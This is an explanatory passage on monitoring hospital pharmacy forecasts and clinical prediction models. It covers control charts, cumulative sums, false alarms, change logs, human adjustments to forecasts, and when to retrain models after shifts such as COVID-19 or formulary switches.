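The basic tool for monitoring forecast errors is the control chart. A planner plots each period's error and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from the usual average. (The standard deviation measures how widely the errors normally vary.) Because the planner checks each point separately, a large change shows up quickly, but a small, lasting one shows up slowly.

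Stock planners often use a tracking signal instead:

> tracking signal = running total of forecast errors ÷ average absolute error

Errors in both directions cancel in the running total, so the signal stays near zero unless the forecast is persistently too high or too low. A common rule is to investigate when the signal goes above 4 or below −4. But if the planner restarts the running total and the average error on the same date, and every later error has the same sign, the signal equals the number of periods. Five weeks of running 5 vials short and five weeks of running 500 short both give a signal of 5. Dividing by the average error from a stable earlier period avoids this problem.

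### A cumulative sum by hand

A cumulative sum chart adds up evidence over time but discards it when errors return to normal. The lecture slides of Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, set out the version for detecting an increase, which is, for errors measured in standard deviations:

> S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

S_t is the sum after period t, which starts at zero, and z_t is the latest error, measured in standard deviations above its usual average. Subtracting the allowance k, commonly 0.5, each period pulls the sum back down when errors vary only as usual. The chart raises an alarm when S_t passes a limit h, here 5. A second sum detects decreases in the same way.

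Suppose a drug's weekly forecast errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 vials. From week 4, a new clinic raises the need for the drug.

| Week | Actual use minus forecast (vials) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | +9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | +14 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | +21 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 6 | +8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 | +19 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 8 | +25 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

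The sum passes 5 in week 8, the fifth week of higher use. An ordinary control chart would not have signaled a change, because no single error exceeds 30 vials. The sum also gives a rough date for the change, which Bourazas estimates as the first period after the sum was last at zero. Here that is week 3, one week before use rose.

Statisticians have calculated how long such charts take, on average, to signal. The figures below for the cumulative sum, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, come from tables published by the software company SAS. Those for the control chart come from JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*.

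| Lasting change in the average error | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alarm) | 370 periods | 465 periods |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum is much faster for small changes and slightly slower for very large ones, so many analysts run both.

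These averages assume that errors follow a bell curve with a known average and spread, and that each error is independent of the one before. Errors in hospital forecasts often aren't independent. An outbreak can push them in the same direction for weeks, and forecasts made several weeks ahead overlap, so one unexpected event can affect several of them. Bourazas describes a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 200 periods. If half of each deviation carries over into the next period, false alarms come every 38 periods instead. The usual remedy is to model the carry-over and run the chart on the remaining error.

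The table also assumes that the error stays at its new level, but many forecasts adjust to new data. Suppose a switch raises weekly use by two standard deviations and the pharmacy forecasts with an eight-week moving average. The error starts at 2 and shrinks by 0.25 each week. Without random variation, the sum passes 5 only in week 6, when the error is down to 0.75 and most of the harm is over. After a rise of one standard deviation, the sum peaks at 1.25 and never raises an alarm. An analyst can avoid this problem by running a second chart that compares actual use with a fixed baseline.

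### False alarms across thousands of items

A hospital pharmacy may stock 2,000 items. If it checks each one weekly, and each item gives a false alarm once every 465 weeks on average, it can expect 2,000 ÷ 465, or about four false alarms a week. If five items a month really change and the charts detect every change, staff would investigate about 22 alarms a month, 17 of them false. If the errors carried over as in Bourazas's example, and false alarms rose in the same proportion, the pharmacy would get more than 20 false alarms a week.

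Raising the limit h from 5 to 6 cuts the false alarms to fewer than two a week but increases the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation change from 10.4 weeks to 12.4. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, across all of a hospital's monitors. Like a higher limit, these procedures require stronger evidence for each alarm, so detection generally takes longer.

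Real prescribing data produce far more alarms than the textbook figures suggest. In *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data*, Walker, Bacon and colleagues (2018) ran cumulative sums with the same k and h on 32 monthly measures of prescribing by English general practices. They combined the results for each of the 209 local bodies that then planned NHS care. Each body received about 4.9 alerts a month, while chance alone should have produced about 0.07. Much of the difference may be real change, but the team estimated each measure's normal variation from only 12 months of data, and its version of the method repeats an alert for as long as a change continues. The team did not formally check how many alerts were useful.

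Walker and colleagues charted each organisation's rank among its peers, which removes most seasonal swings. One measure was the share of desogestrel, a contraceptive, that doctors prescribed as the expensive brand Cerazette. One area rose from about the 9th percentile to the 27th before the chart raised an alarm in August 2013. At first it rose mostly because other areas were switching to the cheap generic version. Comparing a hospital with its peers can therefore reveal that it has missed a switch, but not a shortage that hits every hospital equally.

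### Dating a change afterwards

Change-point detection uses a whole past series to estimate when its level or trend changed. It can help an analyst decide which months to exclude from training, but the estimated date depends on the method. *Trends in Opioid Prescribing for Nonspecific Low Back Pain* applied two algorithms to quarterly data from the University of California, San Francisco. When both were set to find two changes, the first placed them in the second quarter of 2015 and the fourth quarter of 2018, while the second placed them in the third quarter of 2014 and the second quarter of 2018. When the number of changes was not set in advance, the second algorithm found only the 2018 change.

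Totals across many places can hide local changes. *Analysing the trend over time of antibiotic consumption in the community* fitted shared change-points to data from 25 European countries for 1997 to 2017 and found two, in early 2004 and late 2008. Those dates would be of little use for detecting a formulary decision at one hospital. Changes are also hard to detect in very small series, because low volumes make the data noisy. *Data-Driven Identification of Potentially Successful Intervention Implementations* searched opioid prescribing for changes at thousands of English general practices but excluded 237 with fewer than 2,000 patients for this reason. A hospital drug that only a few patients take would have the same problem.

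All three studies analysed prescribing trends rather than forecasts of a hospital's stock. *Robust and Adaptive AI Models for Medication Usage Forecasting Using ICD-9/10 Code* (Li, 2025) is more relevant to hospital pharmacies because it forecasts daily medication use from hospital records. The average error is 5.2% five days ahead and 18.1% ten days ahead, and the model includes a mechanism for detecting drift. The published abstract gives no figure for how long detection takes.

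### A stable year in Amsterdam

Some changes in a hospital do not harm its models. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes the monitoring of a model that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will be positive. The model ran at Amsterdam UMC from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered 3,035 visits, but doctors could not see its predictions. Each month, the team plotted the model's AUROC, its Brier score and a measure of precision on control charts.

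From early 2022, the hospital revised its COVID-19 restrictions and treatment protocols every month. Its patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its control limits, but all three measures of the model's performance stayed within theirs. AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with the 0.75 to 0.81 of earlier tests. A policy of retraining whenever the patient mix changed would have led the hospital to retrain the model with no evident need.

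However, the charts could have missed moderate damage. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, so the scores varied widely by chance. Monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without crossing a limit. The team also calculated the limits from the same year's results, so a model that had been equally poor all year would have passed. The comparison with earlier tests is better evidence that the model's ranking had not worsened.

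Monitoring is less certain to detect a loss of calibration, because the Brier score barely responds to a uniform error. If an otherwise well-calibrated model overestimates every patient's risk by 3.6 percentage points, enough to explain the bed error in Perth, its Brier score worsens by only 0.036², or 0.0013. The monthly score in Amsterdam ranged from 0.076 to 0.114, so an increase that small would be indistinguishable from noise. A bed manager would do better to chart the difference between predicted and actual admissions.

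### Emergency orders, stockouts and overrides

A shortage that lowers the forecast and recorded use together is a silent shift, meaning that it does harm without changing any measure the hospital is watching, including forecast error. Emergency orders, stockouts and requests that wards could not fill may still show the problem, because they don't depend on whether the forecast matches recorded use.

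A pharmacy can chart these events with a version of the cumulative sum for counts. The sum then adds each week's count and subtracts an allowance, which Bourazas calculates from the normal rate λ₀ and the rate worth detecting λ₁:

> k = (λ₁ − λ₀) ÷ (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

If a pharmacy normally places two emergency orders a week and wants to detect a rise to four, k is about 2.9. The sum then rises in any week with three or more orders. Because the count can cover the whole pharmacy, it may reveal a problem that affects many drugs slightly.

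Manual overrides are harder to interpret. A cluster of them may mean that pharmacists know about a change before it appears in the data, or only that a new member of staff distrusts the software. Overrides can also hide a failing model. If a pharmacist corrects a forecast of 50 vials to 400 and the wards use 410, the final order looks accurate, so the hospital has to save and monitor the model's original forecast as well. Stockouts can mislead too, because a late delivery can cause one even when the forecast was right. Hospital studies have not measured how much warning any of these signals give, so the case for using them rests on how ordering works.

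### The case for formal testing

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their proposal separates two questions that hospitals tend to run together. One test looks for a change in the data. Another looks for a fall in performance larger than a tolerance τ, which the hospital sets in advance:

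> M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, and M₁ is its performance now. If both tests find a problem, the hospital looks for the patients most affected and collects their outcomes first. A tolerance prevents alarms at a very large hospital over drops in performance too small to matter. Because the error rate is known, the hospital can also work out how much work the monitors will create before switching them on.

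Dolin and colleagues' argument about false alarms is persuasive, but a valid test can still track the wrong metric. With AUROC as M, the Perth model would have passed every year while its bed error grew. The tests also assume that records within each period are independent, which is doubtful when one outbreak or staff shortage affects a whole ward. A test with few outcomes will often miss a real decline, and Dolin and colleagues list the scarcity of outcomes as an unsolved problem.

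### Detection delay and supplier lead time

An alarm helps a pharmacy only if an extra order can arrive before the stock runs out. Suppose the pharmacy that uses 10 vials a day, waits five days for a delivery and holds a safety stock of 20 vials has weekly forecast errors with a standard deviation of 10 vials. Suppose also that errors on different days are independent and the forecast doesn't adapt. The table uses the cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

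| Rise in weekly use | Extra vials used in five days | Average delay, weekly checks | Average delay, daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vials | 7 | 73 days | about 67 days |
| 30 vials | 21 | 18 days | about 8 days |
| 70 vials | 50 | about 7 days | about 3 days |

The smallest rise takes more than two months to detect, but the safety stock covers it. A rise of 30 vials a week slightly exceeds the safety stock, so the pharmacy could run out for a couple of hours before each delivery until somebody acts.

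The rise of 70 vials doubles the drug's use. Suppose it begins just after a delivery has brought the stock to 160 vials. The stock falls to the reorder level of 70 after four and a half days and runs out on day 8, a day and a half before the next delivery. A weekly check detects the rise on day 7, but an extra order placed then arrives on day 12, too late to prevent the stockout. Daily checks detect it on about day 3, so an extra order arrives on day 8, just as the stock runs out. If withdrawals reach the stock record two days late, even daily checks don't prevent the stockout. Daily checks on 2,000 items would also produce about 30 false alarms a week, compared with four for weekly checks.

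Measured detection delays for supply forecasts come from retail rather than hospitals. Alam and colleagues inserted artificial changes, such as a 20% drop in demand, into daily sales data covering more than 30,000 series. Their system detected about 98% of the changes. The paper gives the typical delay as 4.2 days in one place and 5 in another. If delivery takes five days, a corrected order would arrive nine or ten days after the change. The system raises an alarm when at least three of its four detectors agree. Only one detector tests the inputs and the other three use forecast errors, so a change in the inputs cannot raise an alarm until sales data show that the forecasts are wrong. The reported false alarm rate is 3%. If that rate applies to each item at each check, monitoring 2,000 items would produce about 60 false alarms per check.

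Hospitals that review their forecasts less often take much longer to detect changes. With monthly figures, the average delay is 2.6 months for a change of three standard deviations and more than ten months for a change of one standard deviation.

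## Expert review and change logs

Somebody in the hospital usually knows about an operational change before any monitor could detect it. A committee that replaces a drug decides weeks before the first patient receives the new one, but a chart of forecast errors can show the change only after wards start using it. A hospital can use that knowledge by keeping a change log, a dated record of operational decisions that forecasters check before they order or plan. However, staff often know something will change without knowing by how much, and their corrections sometimes make a forecast worse.

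### What staff know, and when

Pharmacists hear about formulary decisions, contract dates and supplier warnings, and they know how much of an old product is left on the shelf. Ward managers know when nurses are leaving and which beds will probably close as a result. Infection-control nurses learn of vomiting on a ward before the laboratory confirms norovirus, and they decide when everyone there must start wearing gowns.

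Knowing about a change is easier than predicting its effect. In Yokohama, for example, fewer patients received meropenem after it became the preferred carbapenem.

Staff may also notice that a model has gone wrong without being sure why, as nurses did at the University of Michigan.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The university's hospital used a sepsis alert built by Epic Systems, a maker of electronic patient records. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that the alert was going off too often, and the hospital paused it, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI made the decision. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues expand on a 2021 letter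 that used the case to warn doctors about distribution shift. They explain the problem by saying that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many feverish patients now had a virus.

That explanation is plausible, and the problem extended beyond Michigan. Alerts jumped at 24 hospitals in four health systems even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, even if there were more than the nurses could handle, because more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Somebody still had to find the cause of the problem the nurses had reported.

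The model was also weak before the pandemic. A validation study of almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* conflates this study with the events of 2020, but COVID-19 cannot explain errors on patients from 2018. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports later research in which the model did no better than chance when it could use only data from before patients received tests or treatment. Much of its apparent skill probably came from orders that doctors placed because they already suspected sepsis.

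A model that relies on test orders can become less accurate when ordering habits change, as an infection model can when blood cultures are rationed. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a policy to test lactate more often, which would weaken a sepsis model that relies on lactate orders. Whoever writes that policy knows its start date and could tell the people who run the model.

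Most of the letter's practical advice is about making sure such messages arrive. As DHInsights summarises it, the committee should check how data fields map onto a model's inputs before a new record system goes live. Frontline staff should report models that predict too much or too little in particular seasons, and department heads should announce major changes in practice, such as new order sets. Finlayson and colleagues add that the committee needs members who understand both the software and its clinical use, and that it should work through a checklist with the developer. The advice is sensible and drawn from experience, but the letter doesn't compare hospitals that follow it with hospitals that don't.

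In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. Hospitals that follow it would set up formal governance, keep monitoring the quality of their AI tools, and report safety events confidentially. Its definition of an AI tool includes operational software, so the same committee could oversee a demand forecast and a sepsis alert. The guidance is general, so each hospital still has to work out what its staff should record.

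### Expert knowledge in Ethiopian drug forecasts

The most direct test of staff knowledge in drug forecasting is *The missing puzzle piece* (Bilal, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025), a study at a national supplier rather than a hospital. The supplier, the Ethiopian Pharmaceutical Supply Service, buys medicines for the country's public health facilities and distributes them through regional hubs. Its annual forecasts were off by more than 50% on average for 20 of 33 important products, according to *Configuring Forecasting Techniques and Supply Chain Strategies to Enhance Resilience* (Bilal, 2025), a dissertation that includes the study's manuscript. Planners mostly extrapolated in spreadsheets or simple software, and sometimes adjusted the result on gut feeling.

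The team brought six experienced warehouse and inventory staff together for half a day. The staff reviewed monthly distribution figures for the 33 products from December 2017 to July 2022, picked out spikes, long lows and erratic stretches, and explained them from memory. The team then checked these explanations against warehouse records and bin cards (the stock cards kept for each product) and left out transfers inside the organisation. A factor became a model input only if all six experts agreed that it mattered and on why.

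Three factors made it through:

- **Replenishment.** When new stock reached the central warehouse, shipments to hubs and facilities rose. Their shelves needed refilling, and the warehouse needed the space.
- **The annual stock count.** Stores closed for counting in July and August, and facilities stocked up beforehand.
- **Malaria seasons.** Demand for malaria drugs and tests rose from September to December and again from March to May.

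The experts also named COVID-19 and armed conflict, but these were harder to turn into model inputs. Shipments stayed high despite COVID-19 travel restrictions because officials pushed medicines out to facilities before the restrictions took full effect. Conflict closed roads, but deliveries surged whenever a road temporarily reopened. A column marking "pandemic" or "conflict" months would have combined effects that raised shipments with effects that lowered them.

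The team compared forecasts made with and without the three inputs, up to six months ahead. The models were a linear regression, ARIMA (which projects a series from its own past values and errors), TimeGPT (a ready-made forecasting model trained on more than 100 billion data points) and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences). The May 2025 manuscript gives the results only as plots, which show how the models rank but not the size of the gains.

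| Model | Point forecasts with expert inputs | Forecast ranges with expert inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Worse | Better |
| ARIMA | Better | Better |
| TimeGPT | Better | Worse |
| LSTM | Better | Better |

The manuscript's text sometimes contradicts its plots. The text lists regression among the models that gained most, but regression ranks lower with the inputs than without them in the plot of point forecasts. The text also says the LSTM did better without the inputs, which both plots contradict. The published abstract reports significant improvements, especially for classical time-series models, and ARIMA is the only classical model for which the manuscript's text and plots clearly match.

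Even the ARIMA result probably overstates what a planner could achieve. The models received the future values of all three inputs. That is reasonable for a stock count or a malaria season, which come at about the same time each year, but less so for replenishment. Procurement for the service takes 137 days on average, with delays of up to 294 days, so planners could not reliably predict six months ahead when stock would arrive. The experts had also looked at the whole period, including the last year, which the team used for testing, so they could have picked factors partly because they explained odd months in the test data.

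Another drawback of the replenishment input is that the data record shipments from the central warehouse rather than use by patients. A model that learns "shipments rise when stock arrives" is predicting supply. Its forecasts could help the service plan its lorries, but if the service used them to decide how much to buy, low deliveries would lead to low forecasts, as happens after a shortage.

Fitting ARIMA to all the products took 138 seconds with the expert inputs and 96 without, but the team spent about two weeks working with the experts to reconstruct events that nobody had recorded. Bilal and colleagues recommend collecting such information routinely, which would make the reconstruction unnecessary and mean that the inputs no longer benefit from hindsight.

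### What a log entry needs

*Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a technical report on software for forecasting drug sales, gives the most detailed design for such records. Its most useful idea is to store both when each event happened and when the forecasting system received the information. An invoice correction made in May can change the sales figure for March, but a fair test of a forecast issued in April must leave the correction out. The record of a planned promotion likewise needs the intended dates and the date when planners heard about it, and the actual dates must not replace the intended ones afterwards.

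Both authors work for companies that may sell the product. They report no results from real use, so the case for the design rests on its logic. They developed a prototype on one year of synthetic data, with 10,950 daily records for six products in five regions and no missing days or days without sales. The prototype covered only forecasting, and the review process has been specified but not built. They acknowledge this and disclose that some early accuracy figures came from a model whose inputs included information about the day it was predicting.

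A hospital log could apply the same logic with a few fields. The entry below is for the earlier example, in which wards use 400 vials of drug A and 50 of drug B each week, and the committee then makes B the standard choice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Items | Drug A to drug B, one vial for one, with both stock codes |
| Date decided | 3 March |
| Date entered in the log | 5 March |
| Date effective | 1 April |
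| Expected size | 90% of A's use moves to B; plausible range 50–95% |
| End or review date | Permanent; review on 1 July |
| Status | Confirmed |
| Source | Committee minutes; formulary pharmacist |

The range shows how uncertain the order is, since B could need anything from 250 to 430 vials a week. The date of entry matters when analysts later test a model that uses the log. If the pharmacist had entered the switch on 20 April, a fair test would exclude it from the model's inputs for the first 19 days. The status field allows for plans that don't go ahead, such as the doctors' strike in England that the union called off two days before it was due to begin.

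Temporary changes need an end date, which is often the hardest field to fill. A ward manager who closes six beds may not know when they will reopen, and the end of an outbreak is hard to predict. Entering a review date, perhaps a week ahead, is better than leaving the field blank, because a forgotten entry would keep lowering the forecast after the ward had filled up again.

### From entry to order

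The routine below might work for a hospital pharmacy, but it still needs a trial. It combines the advice above with the way ordering works.

1. The person who makes the decision, or first hears of it, files the entry. For a formulary change, this could be the committee's secretary; for a bed closure, the ward manager; for an outbreak, the infection-control nurse on duty.
2. Before each order run, a named pharmacist reads the new entries together with any statistical alarms. An alarm with no matching entry prompts a call to the wards.
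3. The pharmacist estimates the effect and adjusts the forecast. A second person approves large changes.
4. The system saves the model's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the final order separately.
5. On the review date, the pharmacist compares the expected effect with what happened, then closes or extends the entry.

A fixed adjustment to a forecast can become too large over time because many models adapt to a change on their own. Suppose the pharmacist adds 360 vials to the weekly forecast for B, which is exactly right in the first week. The eight-week moving average then rises by 45 vials a week as it includes more weeks at the new level. If the pharmacist keeps adding 360, the forecast is 180 vials too high by week 5 and 360 too high by week 9, and the excess over the first eight weeks totals 1,260 vials. The pharmacist can avoid this by setting the forecast to 410 vials instead of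 adding a fixed amount, then returning to the model's forecast once it reaches that level.

### When human adjustments help

Most of the evidence on manual adjustment comes from companies and laboratory experiments. Bilal and colleagues cite *Against your better judgment?* (2007), by the forecasting researchers Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin, in support of combining models with human judgement. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

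The difference in size is probably because planners make large adjustments when they know something specific, such as a lost contract, and small ones when a number just looks off to them. If so, requiring a reason for every adjustment should discourage the harmful ones.

Experiments suggest that people also use good information badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict product demand with the help of an algorithm that sometimes lacked relevant information the participants had. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights every time, so they trusted it too much when they had valuable information and too little when they had none. A pharmacist who did this after the formulary switch might average the model's 50 vials with the correct 410 and order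 230, leaving the wards 180 short. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut their errors by about a quarter.

The wording of the question also affects forecast accuracy. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compared asking people for a forecast with asking them how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for information that only they had. Asking for the adjustment led to more accurate predictions, because people no longer added their own errors in handling data that the algorithm already used. A log should therefore ask a ward manager how many beds will close and for how long, and let the model forecast the ward's total demand.

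None of these studies took place in a hospital pharmacy, where the incentives differ. A company planner may inflate a forecast out of optimism about sales, but a ward may do so because it fears running out. In Bilal's interviews, a staff member at the Ethiopian supply service said that health facilities often submit inaccurate demand reports because they assume the service won't supply the full amount. If the service then discounts every request, honest facilities receive too little and learn to exaggerate too.

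Adjusting a forecast out of habit can do as much damage as adjusting it out of bias. Suppose a model makes an unbiased forecast of 100 vials a week, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 vials. Its average miss is about 8 vials. A pharmacist who adds 10% every week to be safe raises the average miss to almost 12. The extra vials may prevent some stockouts, but safety stock already exists for that purpose, so the hospital pays for the same protection twice and the forecast no longer shows what anyone expects.

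Unrecorded overrides make all of this impossible to study. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design, each adjustment creates a new version of the forecast that records who made the change, when and why, along with the supporting evidence. The model's original number stays on file. The software also has to show why it sent an item for review, which may help staff spend their time on forecasts where they have something to add.

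### Scoring the adjustments

The usual score is forecast value added:

> forecast value added = error of the model's forecast − error of the adjusted forecast

A positive value means the adjustment helped. If only 75% of A's use moves to B, the model's forecast misses by 300 vials in the first week and the pharmacist's by 60, so the adjustment reduced the error by 240 vials. If the log also records the expected share of 90%, the hospital can compare it with the actual 75% and make a better estimate next time.

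Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn against ranking reviewers by this score, because an experienced pharmacist may get the hardest items and so have the largest errors. They suggest grouping results by reason, difficulty and how far ahead the forecast was made. A hospital might then find that its adjustments for formulary switches work well but those for flu do not.

The score is also less reliable in a pharmacy, because the order affects the recorded outcome. If a pharmacist wrongly cuts a correct forecast and the pharmacy runs out, demand censoring makes the adjustment look perfect and the original forecast look too high. Upward adjustments carry less of this risk, because extra stock allows the pharmacy to meet and record the real need. Downward adjustments therefore need checking against stockouts and unmet requests before they count as successes.

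The log also needs checking. Every few months, an analyst could compare it with the committee's minutes and count the decisions that are missing or were logged after they took effect. If the log is missing half the changes, a pharmacist who finds no entry might dismiss a statistical alarm that was right.

### Forecasting models that read text

Much of what belongs in a change log is already written down in minutes, emails and pharmacists' notes. Language models can now use such text when they forecast. *Context is Key* (2025) is a benchmark that pairs numerical time series with text needed to forecast them accurately. The best method in the study prompted a large language model with the past values and the text. It beat statistical methods and specialised forecasting models, although the language models sometimes made severe errors. Those models date from 2024, and current ones are far more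 capable, so the error rates are probably out of date.

Committee minutes are harder to use than benchmark text written to contain the answer. They may record that members discussed a replacement but not whether they approved it. They seldom include an estimate of how many prescribers will switch, and even a better reader cannot recover a missing estimate. They can also appear weeks after the meeting, when the change may already be in force.

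A safer first use of a language model would be drafting log entries. It could read new minutes, fill in the items and dates, and leave the expected size blank for a pharmacist. The pharmacist would catch a misreading before it affected an order, and the hospital would have a dated entry to score later. If the model changed the forecast directly from the text, a wrong order could be hard to trace to the sentence that caused it.

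## Correcting, retraining or setting aside the model

A hospital that learns of a change from an alarm or its change log still has to decide what to do with the forecasting model. Many teams simply retrain it on the latest data, which can do harm if those data come from an outbreak or a period of rationing. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology laboratories, treats retraining as one option after someone has investigated the cause.

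### Matching the response to the change

When one drug permanently replaces another, an analyst can rewrite the new drug's history as if the switch had already happened. In the earlier switch, the analyst moves 90% of drug A's past weekly use to drug B, adding it to B's existing 50 vials, so both forecasts are right from the first week. Seasonal patterns carry over too. If A's use rose to 500 vials a week every January, B's rebuilt January figure is 50 + 0.9 × 500, or 500 vials a week, although B never had a January peak. The analyst should keep the original records and, after a few weeks, replace the assumed 90% with the observed share.

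A temporary outbreak calls for the opposite treatment, because its data should not shape the forecast for ordinary weeks. Suppose an outbreak doubles weekly use of a drug from 100 vials to 200 for four weeks, after which use returns to 100. A forecast that averages the previous eight weeks underestimates use by a total of 325 vials during the outbreak. When the outbreak ends, the average covers four weeks at 100 and four at 200, so the forecast is 150. It stays there for five weeks, because the first weeks to drop out of the average are the ordinary ones from before the outbreak. By the time the forecast returns to 100, it has overestimated use by a total of 325 vials. A more sophisticated model retrained on the same eight weeks could make the same mistake.

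Excluding the four outbreak weeks returns the forecast to 100 immediately. The analyst can instead mark those weeks with an extra input, so that the model learns a separate level to use in the next outbreak. But that level would be based on a single outbreak, and the next may be quite different. Exclusion also fails if use never comes back down, because it then removes the only data that reflect current conditions. The analyst can check whether use has come down at the review date in the change log.

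After a stockout, the analyst has to repair the recorded demand before any model learns from it. JMS's *Procedure for Filling Order Forms* (2026), from a Ugandan medicines supplier, gives health facilities a simple correction for two months of records:

> adjusted monthly use = recorded use × 30 ÷ (60 − days out of stock)

If a clinic used 300 vials in 60 days but had none for 15 of them, its adjusted use is 200 vials a month rather than 150. The clinic then orders four months' worth minus the stock it holds, so the correction adds 200 vials to the order. QAT's *Annex 2 business rules*, the documentation for a supply-planning tool, makes the same assumption about daily use but calculates unmet demand as a separate figure, which keeps the estimate apart from the hospital's recorded use. Both formulas fail if the drug was missing for the whole period, because they then divide by zero. They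 also don't correct for rationing that kept a few vials on the shelf, because the drug never ran out.

A model can also learn from the incomplete records directly. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) sets out the standard statistical penalty for doing so:

> penalty = −ln f(s) if stock lasted, or −ln(1 − F(x)) if it ran out

Here s is the recorded use, x is the stock available, f is the model's probability density for demand, and F(x) is its probability that demand is at most x. If a stock of 100 vials ran out, a prediction of 120 is not penalised, because the record shows only that wards needed at least 100. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset from fresh-food shops, instead supports a two-step approach. Analysts first estimate the demand missing from the hours without stock, using discounts, weather and the calendar, and then forecast from the repaired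 series.

Retraining without any repair makes the rationed level the new baseline, so the pharmacy keeps ordering too little even after the supplier recovers.

When nobody can explain why the forecasts have gone wrong, it is unclear which data to keep. The pharmacy can then set the model aside for the affected items, base orders on a short-term average of recent use with a larger margin, and have a pharmacist approve each order. The fallback must not share the model's fault. If the problem is hidden rationing, an average of recorded use is no safer than the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends deciding in advance at what level of error to suspend a tool, and keeping a plan for returning to an earlier version. The suspended model can keep producing forecasts that aren't used for ordering, and the hospital can bring it back once they have been more accurate than the fallback for several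 weeks. Few hospitals may have such a plan, since the systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that many models in clinical use lack an updating strategy.

Retraining may not help even when the cause is known. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested models on eight supply-chain tasks, none of them in hospitals, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each model gave a set of possible answers that was meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. The share of sets that did so fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another, although all eight tasks faced the same disruption and tests detected a distribution shift in every one. Quarterly retraining helped on one task, helped partly on another and did nothing for a third. The models that relied most heavily on a single input tended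 to fail worst, which suggests that hospitals should check such models first.

### When a model learns from its own effects

A model that changes what staff do also changes the data for its next training round. Suppose a model flags a patient as likely to die, and doctors act on the warning and save the patient. The record now shows a high-risk patient who survived, so a model retrained on such records learns that the same warning signs are less dangerous than they are.

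*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used intensive care records to simulate retraining a model after its own warnings had changed patients' outcomes. The researchers divided the data into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and changed some outcomes in the next period as if doctors had acted on its warnings. Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining cut AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. The share of survivors whom the model did not flag fell from 44% to 27%. Removing the patients on whom doctors had acted recovered only part of the lost performance.

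The effect looks much smaller for a model in real use. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025). Each round of retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. The larger drop in the earlier simulation may come partly from a second assumption, that 1% of patients whom the model correctly classified as safe would die because staff neglected them.

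Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate from the training data may help. But this group also includes ordinary false alarms, so the retrained model would have fewer examples of them to learn from.

These results come from patient-risk models, but a bed forecast could create the same problem. If a forecast of 30 admissions leads managers to send five patients elsewhere, the hospital records 25, and retraining on that number lowers the next forecast. A record of the diversions would let an analyst add the five patients back.

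The analyst also has to choose how much history to use for retraining. Guan and colleagues describe a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the rate of false alarms while AUROC looked stable. In that study, retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone. But after a permanent drug switch, the full history is a poor choice unless the analyst first links the two drugs' records.

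### How often to retrain

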